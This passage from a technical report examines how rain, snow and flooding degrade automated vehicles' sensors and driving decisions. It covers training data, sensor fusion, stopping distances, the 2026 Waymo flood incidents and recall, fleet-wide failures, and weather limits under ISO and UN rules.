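There are narrow exceptions. RainSense, which Xia and colleagues used to check their artificial rain, covers measured natural rain, but its target is always a dummy 20 m away. Raisuddin and colleagues measured drop sizes as well as rain rate, but their rain came from sprinklers. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) introduces 1,231 camera images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m, but all the rain in them is artificial, with the same nominal rate of 64 mm/h.

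### Training on real bad weather

The obvious remedy for unfamiliar weather is to train the software on it. When Tang and colleagues trained their detector on snowy drives instead of clear ones, its score in snow rose from 64.2 to 67.4, recovering about a third of the loss. Much of the remaining loss may be impossible to recover through training, because snow hides parts of cars and weakens their echoes.

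However, training on snow lowered the detector's score in clear weather by 4 points. An equal mix of snowy and clear frames worked nearly as well as the best alternative in each condition, provided that the team also used extra frames labelled by software. Adding such frames from the clear drives alone raised the clear-trained detector's score in snow to 67.9, a slightly larger gain than the first detector had got from real snow.

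These gains held in real weather, but the snow in the test came from the same three days as the snow in the training data. Snow with different flakes, or on another car's sensors, would be a harder test. *AW-MoE* (2026) found that when a single model was trained on several types of weather, improvements for one type conflicted with those for another and performance became unstable. The paper's alternative uses separate parts of the model for different types of weather.

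### Training on simulated weather

Simulated weather is cheaper, because developers can add it to clear recordings and keep the existing labels. Anand and colleagues added snow to clear lidar recordings, using a physical model of the flakes and a trained network to adjust the strength of the echoes. They trained the same detector on five sets of 4,000 frames and tested each version on recordings of real snow from CADC.

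| Training data | Score for cars in real snow |
|---|---|
| Clear weather | 6.8 |
| Simulated snow | 28.4 |
| Half clear weather, half real snow | 32.6 |
| Half simulated snow, half real snow | 39.5 |
| Real snow | 47.9 |

Training perception software on simulated snow greatly improved its performance, and the improvement carried over to real snow. Training with real snow still helped more, even when it made up only half the training data.

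However, the table exaggerates the importance of snow. The clear recordings came from another country and a different lidar, with 64 laser channels instead of 32, so training on CADC also taught the detector about the Canadian sensor and streets. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, where the car and lidar stayed the same, switching from clear to snowy training data added only 3 points, not 41. The two studies used different detectors and scoring rules, but such a large difference suggests that much of the gap in the table has little to do with weather.

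Simulated rain can apparently be useful for training perception software even when it is inaccurate. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found most simulation methods so unrealistic that it tested detectors only on real rain. Yang and colleagues later improved lidar detection in Waymo's recordings of real rain by training on simulated rain and spray. They made every spray droplet 1 mm wide, although real ones vary widely in size.

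Dreissig and colleagues note that researchers often call simulated weather realistic if training on it improves detection in real weather. Such a simulation may not be good enough for a safety test, because training on it could help a detector ignore stray points even if it leaves out the conditions in which the detector fails.

### Cleaning images and point clouds

Developers can try to remove the effects of weather from the sensor data instead of changing the detector. Simple lidar filters delete points with few neighbours, since snowflakes usually produce isolated returns. Distant objects also produce few points, so these filters can delete a faraway pedestrian along with the snow. Newer filters account for distance, and some also use the strength of each return.

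In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, filtering made almost no difference on CADC but raised the average score by 6.72% on a dataset from northern Michigan, which had heavier snow and more detailed lidar. The gain depended on the snow and the sensor, and filtering cannot restore echoes that never reached the sensor.

Tang and colleagues found that filtered snow recordings could not replace clear ones in training. In clear weather, a detector trained on recordings cleaned by the better of two filters scored 68.8, compared with 69.2 for one trained on unfiltered snow and 73.5 for one trained on clear recordings.

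There is less evidence from real weather for camera images. *WeatherRemover* (2026) describes a network that removes rain and snow from pictures. About 18,000 of its roughly 19,000 training images show synthetic weather, and the researchers used 1,000 real traffic images to check its performance in real rain and fog. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) also relies mainly on computer-altered data, with 442 samples of real fog as a further check.

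*From Fog to Failure* (2025) reports that haze-removal software can make detection worse when images are already clear. A car that uses this software therefore needs a reliable way to determine when to switch it on.

### Confidence scores in real rain

If software can't avoid errors in bad weather, it would help if its confidence scores showed when errors were likely. Researchers check this by comparing confidence with accuracy. If a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 80% but only 60 are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all levels of confidence, weighted by the number of boxes at each level.

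Mahin and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain. For DETR, a detector based on a newer type of network, it rose from 44 to 55. The three YOLO detectors stayed at about 2 points or less in all conditions, so their confidence scores remained accurate on average in real rain without special training.

But calibration error doesn't account for missed objects, because they have no box and therefore no confidence score. YOLO11m's calibration error in rain was only 1.6 points, yet it missed 58% of the people in the images. Calibration error is also an average, so it can hide a few confident mistakes.

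A better estimate of uncertainty would also cover the places where the detector found nothing. It would separate uncertainty due to poor data, such as when spray hides the road, from uncertainty due to unfamiliar data, such as an image that may be clear but is unlike anything in training. More training can help with unfamiliar data but not much with poor data. Iqbal and colleagues warn that if perception software leaves out this uncertainty, later steps will treat its output as more certain than it is.

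### Why sensors can fail together

One sensor can detect what another misses, but multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if they fail independently. In that case, a camera and a lidar that each miss one pedestrian in 100 would both miss the same one about once in 10,000 encounters.

That is correct only if the failures are independent, and weather makes them happen together. The same shower puts drops on the camera's window, scatters the lidar's light and wets the radar's cover. The following illustrative figures assume that 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain.

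| Sensor | Misses in dry weather | Misses in heavy rain | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Lidar | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Radar | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates for the camera and lidar gives an estimate that both miss the same pedestrian about once in 28,000 encounters. But in heavy rain each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians, so both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 encounters. Since heavy rain accounts for one encounter in 20, the true rate is about 1 in 2,000, which is 14 times the estimate.

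Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the camera and lidar fail independently in heavy rain. A person in a dark coat behind a truck's spray is hard for both sensors to detect. If the lidar missed half of the people that the camera missed in heavy rain, instead of a tenth, the rate would be about 1 in 400.

The example also assumes that the car reacts if any one sensor detects the pedestrian. Such a car would brake whenever any one sensor detected an object that wasn't there, too. If the camera and the lidar both had to detect the pedestrian, the car would miss 19% of pedestrians in heavy rain.

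### What radar adds

The usual reply is that sensors at different wavelengths still fail differently, and the example supports this. If radar misses only 2% of pedestrians in heavy rain, adding it makes the car 50 times less likely to miss someone, cutting the rate at which all the sensors miss from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the three overall rates is still badly wrong, because it gives about 1 in 14 million.

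Results from K-Radar show the same pattern in real weather. *RADE-Net* (2026), which presents a new radar detector, lists earlier systems' scores for detecting cars. In the table, TED-S and TED-M are two versions of the same detector, and only TED-M uses a camera.

| Sensors | Software | Normal weather | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | TED-S | 74.3 | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| Camera and lidar | TED-M | 77.2 | 54.3 | 36.3 |
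| Camera and radar | DPFT | 55.7 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Radar | RTNH | 49.9 | 42.0 | 44.5 |

Adding a camera to the lidar raised the score by about 3 points in normal weather, by less than 1 in rain and not at all in heavy snow. The systems with radar scored much lower in normal weather but lost only about 5 points in heavy snow, where they outperformed the others.

The drives in different weather groups differed in more than weather. Radar alone scored 56.7 under overcast skies and 49.9 in normal weather, even though clouds don't improve radar. Still, the lidar systems lost about half their score in heavy snow, a much larger change than the radar difference.

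The software matters as much as the choice of sensors. EchoFusion, another system that combines camera and radar, scored 51.5 in normal weather but 14.2 in sleet, where DPFT scored 51.6. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) argues for adding radar because other remedies are of limited help once weather has badly corrupted the lidar data. But *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, which reviews 66 studies, lists the lack of validation in real weather as a persistent gap.

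In March 2018 and January 2019, engineers tested five ordinary car models with driver assistance on a track in Ohio for the US Federal Highway Administration. *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) reports that results varied between cars and sometimes between runs of the same car.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) reports that under sprayed water, some cars treated the rain as an obstacle and braked, at times very harshly, while others lost track of the car ahead and sped up. Most corrected themselves quickly. Cars with radar and cameras had trouble less consistently than the one that relied on cameras alone, as expected from the reply about wavelengths. But every car that engineers tested with ice on its sensors failed to work properly.

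Instead of guessing, a developer can count how often all the sensors miss the same person in the same rain. In the illustrative example, that happens once in 5,000 encounters in heavy rain. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the developer would need about 15,000 encounters in heavy rain with no such miss. Mahin and colleagues used ACDC rain images that contain 1,826 labelled people, and they don't report how hard it was raining.

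## Testing driving decisions in bad weather

Rain shortens the range of an automated vehicle's sensors, so the vehicle can detect everything within that range and still drive too fast. The planner therefore has to set the speed according to how far the sensors can detect objects at that moment.

### Clear road or unseen road

When a lidar pulse returns from the road surface 60 m ahead, nothing solid was in its way, so the software can mark the stretch up to that point as clear. If a pulse never returns, there may have been nothing within range, but rain may also have scattered the light, or a puddle may have reflected it away from the car.

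One common solution is to divide the surroundings into cells and mark each one as free, occupied or unknown. A list of detected objects can't distinguish free space from unknown space, because the list is empty both on a clear road and when rain has blinded every sensor.

For each direction, the planner also needs an estimate of the distance within which the sensors would almost certainly have detected an object. This distance depends on the object. In the same shower, a lidar might reliably detect a white van up to 100 m away but a pedestrian in a dark coat only up to 40 m away. On a city street, the planner should use the shorter distance.

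A careful planner keeps the car slow enough to stop if something is standing just beyond the distance its sensors can see, as drivers do when they slow down for a blind bend. But a car that treated every unknown cell in its map as an obstacle would hardly move. Parked cars hide parts of the street, and a wet road returns so few lidar points that much of the lane ahead can become unknown. Developers therefore need a rule for which unknown cells the car may drive towards, and how fast, and an assessor should ask to see it.

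An empty track is a good place to test whether a car slows down when its sensing range shrinks. The tester can shorten the range with artificial rain or by deleting all sensor returns from beyond 40 m. A test that counted only collisions would pass a car that kept going at full speed, since there is nothing on the track to hit.

### How fast a car can go with 70 m of sight

The distance a car needs to stop is

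*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*fg*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The friction, *f*, is the largest braking force the tyres can produce, divided by the car's weight. Setting *d* to the sensing range and solving for *v* gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

*v* = √((*fgt*)² + 2*fgd*) − *fgt*

On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, an automated car with a delay of 0.5 seconds can stop in time from about 99 km/h if its lidar detects an obstacle at 110 m, the range assumed earlier for dry air. If the range falls to 70 m, as calculated for rain of 100 mm/h, the car can stop in time from about 78 km/h. A human driver who also sees 70 m ahead but takes 1.5 seconds to start braking can stop in time from about 66 km/h.

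The automated vehicle can therefore drive 12 km/h faster than the human driver and still stop in time, but only if it detects that its range has shrunk. If it stays at 99 km/h, it will be going about 64 km/h when it hits an obstacle it first detected at 70 m. At 66 km/h, reacting a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by about 18 m, much less than the 40 m of range the lidar lost.

The delay may also grow in rain. If the software takes another half-second to confirm that an object isn't a cluster of raindrops, the safe speed drops from 78 to 71 km/h. Testers should therefore measure the delay in rain instead of assuming the dry-weather figure.

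A quick reaction helps less on slippery roads, because braking takes up a larger share of the stopping distance. The table gives the highest safe speeds when visibility is 70 m, using rough values for friction.

| Road | Friction | Machine, 0.5 s delay | Person, 1.5 s delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 106 km/h | 84 km/h | 22 km/h |
| Wet | 0.4 | 78 km/h | 66 km/h | 12 km/h |
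| Packed snow | 0.2 | 56 km/h | 50 km/h | 6 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 40 km/h | 37 km/h | 3 km/h |

All these figures assume a straight, level road and a stationary obstacle. On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car covers part of the same 70 m.

### Following and braking

If two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the gap between them only has to cover the distance the rear car travels before it starts braking. At 78 km/h, that is about 11 m for an automated vehicle and 32 m for a human driver. But if the car in front has better tyres and brakes with a friction coefficient of 0.5, while the automated vehicle behind has 0.4, the automated vehicle needs about 23 m. If the car in front hits something and stops instantly, the automated vehicle needs its full stopping distance of 70 m. A longer gap also keeps the sensors out of the thickest spray.

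Braking and steering both use the tyres' grip. The two forces act at right angles, so a car that uses 60% of its grip to get round a bend still has about 80% available for braking. On ice the tyres have little grip, so a planner should finish slowing down before the bend begins.

Braking hard for no reason is also dangerous on a wet road, because the driver behind may have worn tyres or react slowly. In the Ohio track tests, some cars braked hard for sprayed water. A fair test of braking therefore includes runs in which the car should not brake.

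### Estimating grip

These calculations took the friction as given, but a moving car has to estimate it. When a car brakes, its tyres turn slightly slower than they would if rolling freely, a difference engineers call slip. The same braking force causes more slip on ice than on dry asphalt, so software can estimate grip by comparing wheel speed with the car's actual speed.

In gentle driving, though, the difference in slip between surfaces is too small to measure reliably. The estimate becomes accurate only when the tyres are close to their limit, such as when the anti-lock brakes activate. It also describes only the road under the car, not the road 70 m ahead, which a car at 78 km/h reaches in about three seconds.

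Software can estimate grip further ahead by classifying the road surface in camera images as dry, wet, snowy or icy. Infrared sensors can help, because water and ice absorb different wavelengths. These methods identify the surface but don't measure its friction, which also depends on the tyres, the asphalt and the speed. A wet road might have a friction coefficient of 0.4 or 0.7. If the vehicle can detect obstacles 70 m ahead and brakes after a half-second delay, the highest safe speed is 78 km/h at the lower value and 100 km/h at the higher one.

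Human drivers can't measure friction either, but they notice when the steering feels light or another car slides, and many know that bridges freeze before other roads. An automated vehicle can use some of the same evidence, and cars in a fleet can send slip measurements to those behind them. On a road that no car has used since it froze, the planner still has to make a cautious assumption about friction.

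### Judging standing water

At speed, even a few millimetres of water on the road can be dangerous. If the tread can't push the water aside fast enough, the tyre aquaplanes, meaning it rides up on the water and loses most of its grip.

Deeper water can lift the car. A 2.2-tonne car might have a body 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide, with its underside 15 cm above the road. If the body were a watertight box, the car would float in water about 40 cm deep. At about 27 cm, the water would carry half the car's weight, which would halve the grip of its tyres. A current could then push it sideways. Real cars leak and have wheel arches, so these depths are approximate.

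Cameras, lidar and radar can't measure the depth of muddy water ahead. A camera shows only the surface, a smooth pool reflects most of a lidar's light away from the car, and water absorbs radar's 77 gigahertz radio waves within a millimetre. Some off-road vehicles have ultrasonic sensors that measure the depth, but only once the vehicle is in the water.

A detailed map can help an automated vehicle estimate the depth of floodwater. If the map puts the lowest point of an underpass at 12.0 m above sea level, and the water's edge meets the road at 12.5 m, the water is half a metre deep at the lowest point. This works only if the software locates the edge accurately and the road still has the shape recorded in the map. The estimate wouldn't reveal a missing manhole cover or a washed-out road.

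People usually judge the depth of water on a road indirectly, by looking at how far it comes up a kerb or a parked car's wheels and whether the cars ahead get through or turn back. These cues can mislead, because a truck can get through water that would stop a small car. Perception software already tracks other vehicles, so developers could have the planner use the same cues, but they would have to build and test this capability.

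A test of how automated vehicles respond to water on the road needs both shallow and deep water that look alike from the car, because a car that refused to enter any puddle would pass a test that used only deep water.

| Response | Shallow water | Deep water |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on slowly | Correct | The car may stall, float or lose control |
| Stops in the lane | Blocks traffic for no reason | Avoids the deepest water but blocks traffic, and the water may rise |
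| Turns back or takes another lane | Makes the trip longer | Correct, if the other route is safe |

### The flood recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed down and then drove into floodwater. The water swept it into a creek, according to AJC (2026), the website of the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*.

Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect water in a lane that may be too deep to cross. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the report doesn't show whether the software underestimated the danger or followed a rule to slow down instead of stopping. Such a rule might explain why the problem is limited to faster roads, where stopping risks a rear-end crash, but this is a guess.

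On the day of the accident, Waymo limited where and when its whole fleet could drive, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and asked for an amended report. The interim measures made cars less likely to encounter a flood on a fast road, but neither Waymo's report nor NHTSA's reply describes any change to what a car would do if it encountered one.

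### Atlanta, 20 May

A month after the San Antonio accident, more than 5 cm of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. A journalist's Waymo trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours (AJC, 2026).

The car got stuck three times. It first pulled over for safety, but into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stopped for several minutes before getting out by itself. It then reached a flooded road under a bridge. Cars in the left lane were getting through easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it out again.

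This is one passenger's account, but it covers several of the decisions a planner has to make in bad weather. The software chose a bad place to stop, failed to slow down for water and, under the bridge, either didn't use the evidence from the other lane or gave it too little weight. The interim limits on faster roads would not have prevented the first mistake, which happened in a car park.

The flooding began before the National Weather Service issued an alert. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that an empty Waymo got stuck before the company's other internal triggers could take effect. Waymo said only one of its cars in the city needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed.

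Human drivers also got into trouble in the same storm. The Watchers (2026), a site that reports on natural hazards, describes a woman stranded on the roof of her car until a passing couple rescued her. These reports can't show whether people or Waymo's software judged the water better, because nobody counted how many human drivers and Waymo cars reached a flooded road and turned back.

### San Francisco, 18 November

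In San Francisco, the best-documented problem was the opposite one, a car that stopped. At about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city posted that their Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that they could no longer reach the company's support staff.

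Another Waymo broke down or got stuck on Bayshore Boulevard, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in the floodwater elsewhere on the boulevard.

Waymo suspended service shortly after 11, about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car blocked the lane. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the suspension covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and had already scaled back operations.

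Stopping in front of the water was probably safer for anyone in the car than driving into it, as the San Antonio car did, but it made the flood worse for everyone else on Oak Street. A developer can reduce either error by changing how cautious the planner is about water, but this tends to increase the other. Reducing both requires a better estimate of the water's depth or a better choice of where to wait.

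### Where a stopped car is safe

A minimal risk condition is supposed to be a stable stop, but a stop that is safe in dry weather may not be safe in a storm. Water can rise around a car stopped in a dip. On a fast road in heavy rain, other drivers may see a car stopped in its lane too late. A person driving at 90 km/h on a wet road who can see only 70 m ahead would hit it at about 69 km/h, even after braking.

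The planner needs to choose a stopping place while the car can still reach it. A good place is out of the traffic lanes, on higher ground, and clear of junctions and fire station exits. If the sensors are already failing, driving a short distance at walking pace to a side street may be safer than stopping immediately. To test this, the assessor can block or flood the nearest lay-by and see where the car goes instead.

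Stopped cars can also delay emergency services. On 20 December 2025, for example, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, and people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie says the city heard that Waymos were blocking some emergency vehicles, and that the company took its cars off the road after a call to its chief executive.

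Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. That may be right, but storms also cut power, so a car may encounter dark traffic lights and flooded streets on the same trip.

### One mistake in many cars

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars with the same software can all make the same one in the same storm.

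Suppose 300 cars meet a flooded road during a storm. If each driver independently has a 1% chance of driving in, about three will do so, and almost never more than ten. If the cars instead share software with a 1% chance of misjudging that kind of flood, none of them drives in during 99 storms out of 100, and all of them do in the remaining storm. The average is three cars per storm in both cases, but 300 cars at once may be more than rescuers can handle.

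Real fleets fall between these extremes because each car approaches different water from a different angle. In Atlanta, only some of the cars got stuck. The blackout was closer to the bad extreme because the same unusual condition affected much of the fleet at once.

A fleet can also share faults that aren't about weather. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These faults still matter in a flood, because closed lanes and police officers often keep traffic out of the water.

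When many cars need help at once, there may not be enough staff to help them promptly. Ten remote agents who each need five minutes to free a car can easily handle a few calls an hour, but if 100 cars stop at the same moment, the last ten wait 45 minutes for an agent. The passenger in San Francisco suspected that too many people were calling support, though Waymo may use different staff to answer passengers and to move cars. A developer's evidence should include waiting times when a large part of the fleet stops together.

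### Withdrawing the whole fleet

A single operator can also correct a mistake across its whole fleet at once. Waymo applied its interim flood measures to every affected vehicle within a day. An ordinary recall often depends on thousands of owners taking their cars to a dealer, and no regulator can change how every human driver behaves overnight. After the blackout, Waymo prepared another fleet-wide update to give its cars "specific power outage context", a phrase quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

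The operator can also take all its cars off the road. Waymo paused its San Francisco service for a flash flood warning in December 2025, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports. In May 2026 it stopped service in five cities because of flood risk, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It also suspended freeway rides across the United States that month, and Quartz (2026) reports that it was updating its software to handle construction zones and detect flooded roads.

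Atlanta's service resumed after a week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC this was too soon and that regulators should make companies demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before their cars enter service. Witherite's firm may benefit from claims against such companies, but a pause alone doesn't show that the cars handle floods any better.

Pausing a service also has drawbacks. Passengers lose their transport at short notice, perhaps when they most need to get home, and a region-wide pause affects even districts with dry streets. Cars already on the road still have to reach a safe place, possibly through the same water. The pause on 23 November avoided much of this problem because it began at 4 am, before the forecast storms arrived.

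Central control is a clear advantage when a storm is forecast or when one accident reveals a fault that the operator can work around. It helps much less in a sudden flood, when the cars depend on their own software and may all share the same weakness. Floods can also have causes other than weather, such as a burst water main. AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond in that case, and the company didn't answer.

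## Setting a weather limit and knowing when it is crossed

An operator that pauses its fleet before a storm needs a rule for when the weather is too bad, and so does a car caught in a sudden shower. The rule can be a numerical limit. For example, a developer might include rain of up to 50 mm/h in a car's operational design domain (ODD), but would also need to specify the area and time over which to average the rain.

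### A gauge, a radar map and a car's beam

Jones and colleagues point out that mm/h can describe one minute of rain in a gauge or ten years of rain over the whole UK. Even commonly used measurements sample very different amounts of a shower.

A rain gauge collects water through an opening of at most about a tenth of a square metre, often over one-minute intervals. If a shower moves at 36 km/h, a 600 m strip of it passes over the gauge in a minute, and the reading is roughly the average along that strip. The gauge does not measure the rain 200 m to either side.

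Weather radar covers a much larger area almost instantly. The Met Office uses 15 radars across the UK, with some data from neighbouring networks, to map the rain every five minutes. The map is made up of square pixels, typically 500 m or 1 km wide, each with a single average value. A car at 100 km/h can cross eight 1 km pixels before the next map arrives.

A car's radar or lidar samples a narrow beam, perhaps 10 to 200 m long, almost instantaneously. That beam can pass through a burst of rain that misses the rain gauge and that weather radar averages out across a pixel. Smaller pixels reduce the problem but don't remove it, because turbulence makes rain vary at every scale down to about a metre.

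### A peak inside a 50 mm/h pixel

To find out how much this matters, Jones and colleagues simulated the rain inside one pixel, a 2 km by 2 km square with an average rainfall rate of 50 mm/h. They used radar data from a storm that disrupted London and south-east England on 23 June 2016 to calculate how the rain's variability changed with the size of the area. They then used this pattern to add realistic variation within the square, down to patches about 1 m wide.

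In one example, a car is travelling at a speed that is safe only if its 77 gigahertz radar can detect obstacles 200 m away. Tests have shown that the radar works normally as long as rain removes no more than 9 dB of the signal on the way out and back. Uniform rain of 50 mm/h removes 8.88 dB on the way to an obstacle 200 m away and back, so the car seems to be just within its limit.

The car then drives through the heaviest part of the square, where the rain exceeds 150 mm/h in places. Over the worst 200 m, the loss is 13.90 dB. The weather data still give 50 mm/h, so the system would wrongly determine that it was inside its ODD.

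By the radar equation used earlier, the extra loss would cut the radar's range from 200 m to about 170 m if the rain were equally heavy along the beam. That is a moderate reduction, and at 100 km/h the car would leave the worst stretch after about seven seconds. The danger is that a planner relying on the weather data would keep choosing a speed suited to a 200 m range.

### A lower threshold or a wider margin

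One remedy is to set a lower limit on the rain rate. If the rain varies in the same pattern, an average of 27 mm/h over the square produces a worst loss of 9 dB. A developer whose radar had passed a test in uniform rain of 50 mm/h would therefore set the limit at 27 mm/h, averaged over a 2 km by 2 km pixel. This protects the car on the worst path but also keeps it off the road in a lot of rain that its radar could handle.

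The other remedy is to add a margin to the expected loss. Jones and colleagues divided the square into 16,384 straight paths, each 250 m long. On about 40% of them, the true loss was higher than the loss estimated from the pixel's average. Adding 5 dB to the estimate covered 95% of the paths, and with weather data in 500 m pixels, 3 dB was enough.

Uniform rain of 50 mm/h weakens the radar signal by about 11 dB over 250 m, so the radar would have to tolerate a loss of about 16 dB, or 14 dB with the finer weather data. Finer weather data can therefore make up for a less capable radar.

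A margin that covers 95% of paths may cover fewer than 95% of trips. A car driving straight across the square passes through eight paths, so up to 40% of crossings could include a path beyond the margin. The true share is probably lower, because the worst paths tend to lie close together.

Jones and colleagues don't recommend either remedy yet, and the figures depend on several assumptions:

- The pattern comes from one storm with very uneven rain. Steadier frontal rain would need a smaller correction.
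- The drops follow the Marshall-Palmer distribution and are spherical.
- Only drops in the air weaken the signal. Spray and water on the radar's cover would add to the loss.
- The pixel's average is correct, although weather radar can be wrong by a factor of about two.

The last assumption may matter most. If the weather data gave 27 mm/h when the true average was 54 mm/h, the car could drive under the lower limit even though the loss over the worst 200 m would be more than 13.90 dB. If the data gave 50 mm/h when the true average was 100 mm/h, the loss over a typical 250 m path would be about 18 dB, more than the 16 dB the margin allows.

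### How close is the car to its limit?

The car has to compare its current operational domain, the conditions it is actually in, with its ODD. Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. If the uncertainty in the limit is Δ*T*, and the uncertainty in the actual rain rate is Δ*A*, the uncertainty in the gap between them is

*E* = √(Δ*A*² + Δ*T*²)

At Cardington, Δ*A* reached about 20 mm/h in the heaviest rain. If Δ*T* were 10 mm/h, *E* would be about 22 mm/h, and halving Δ*T* with better tests would reduce *E* only to about 21 mm/h. A developer in this position would gain more from better information about the rain on the road than from a better rain facility.

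Rainfall at a car's location is hard to measure accurately. Smith and colleagues describe their five disdrometers as about as good as an outdoor site can offer, and most roads have only weather radar, which is much coarser. Even if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 mm/h, a car with a limit of 100 mm/h would need a reading below about 67 mm/h to be 95% sure of being within it.

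Precision matters less when the weather is far from the limit. If a car can handle anything lighter than a thunderstorm, Jones and colleagues consider a forecast with no chance of thunderstorms sufficient.

How often a limit is crossed also depends on the place. Building guidelines for London allow for two-minute bursts of rain at 80 mm/h about twice a year, and at 320 mm/h about once in 500 years. Research suggests that near-extreme one-minute rates in the tropics are 150 mm/h or more. The same limit would therefore interrupt a taxi service more often in Malaysia than in London.

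### How standards describe the weather

ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) is the international standard for describing an ODD. According to Smith and colleagues, it mentions the need to state the area and time over which a rain rate applies. For fog, it suggests using meteorological optical range, provided that only fog is reducing visibility.

This condition is necessary because rain also reduces visibility, and a limit based on visibility doesn't suit every sensor. At Cardington, visibility was related to radar echo strength differently in the heavy rain than in the lighter rain later that day. A visibility of 500 m could therefore correspond to different radar losses, depending on drop size.

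The British standards body, BSI, publishes PAS 1883:2025, a free guide to applying the ISO standard. BSI says the guide, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), replaces an earlier specification and supports the monitoring of automated driving systems in operation. It covers level 3, at which the system drives but a person must take over when asked, and level 4. BSI's list of its contents includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

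Under this guidance, the rain rate at Cardington would have a sampling area of "point" and a time interval of 60 seconds, while the 27 mm/h limit would have an area of 2 km by 2 km. The 2020 edition already included the type of rain, as Jones and colleagues had urged, because showers, frontal rain and hill rain have different drop sizes.

Smith and colleagues note that the standards don't yet explain how to express uncertainty, and that the description of snow needs more work. The guidance also leaves the choice of area and time to the developer, so two developers could follow it correctly and publish limits of 50 and 27 mm/h for the same radar.

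ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, which means avoiding hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. For example, a radar can work as designed but miss a pedestrian in heavy rain. Xia and colleagues explain that, in this approach, rain is a trigger condition that can push perception beyond its limits and lead to missed objects, false objects or wrong decisions. An assessor can ask the developer which kinds of rain trigger each error and whether the ODD excludes those kinds of rain.

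### The new UN rules

A UN committee adopted the first worldwide regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reports that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support it.

The United Nations sent the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it is pending until the end of January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date. UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

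The regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. To apply this standard to a storm, an assessor would have to decide how well a competent person would drive in it, and whether that person would have set out at all.

The United States and China don't belong to the agreement behind Regulation 185. They take part in a parallel system of global technical regulations, whose member countries established a regulation for automated driving at the same session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Its proposed text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case for the whole driving task, and a way to monitor vehicles after they enter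 service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

BSI calls defining the ODD an essential step in developing the safety case, so a developer should justify its weather limit in that case. Monitoring can then show whether the limit was right. Draft guidance for the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers ODDs and how a system should perform in normal, critical and failure situations.

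In the United States, NHTSA can already act when a weather problem appears in vehicles on the road, as it did with Waymo's flood recall. It could treat a failure to keep sensors clear as a safety defect.

### Estimating rain with the car's own lidar

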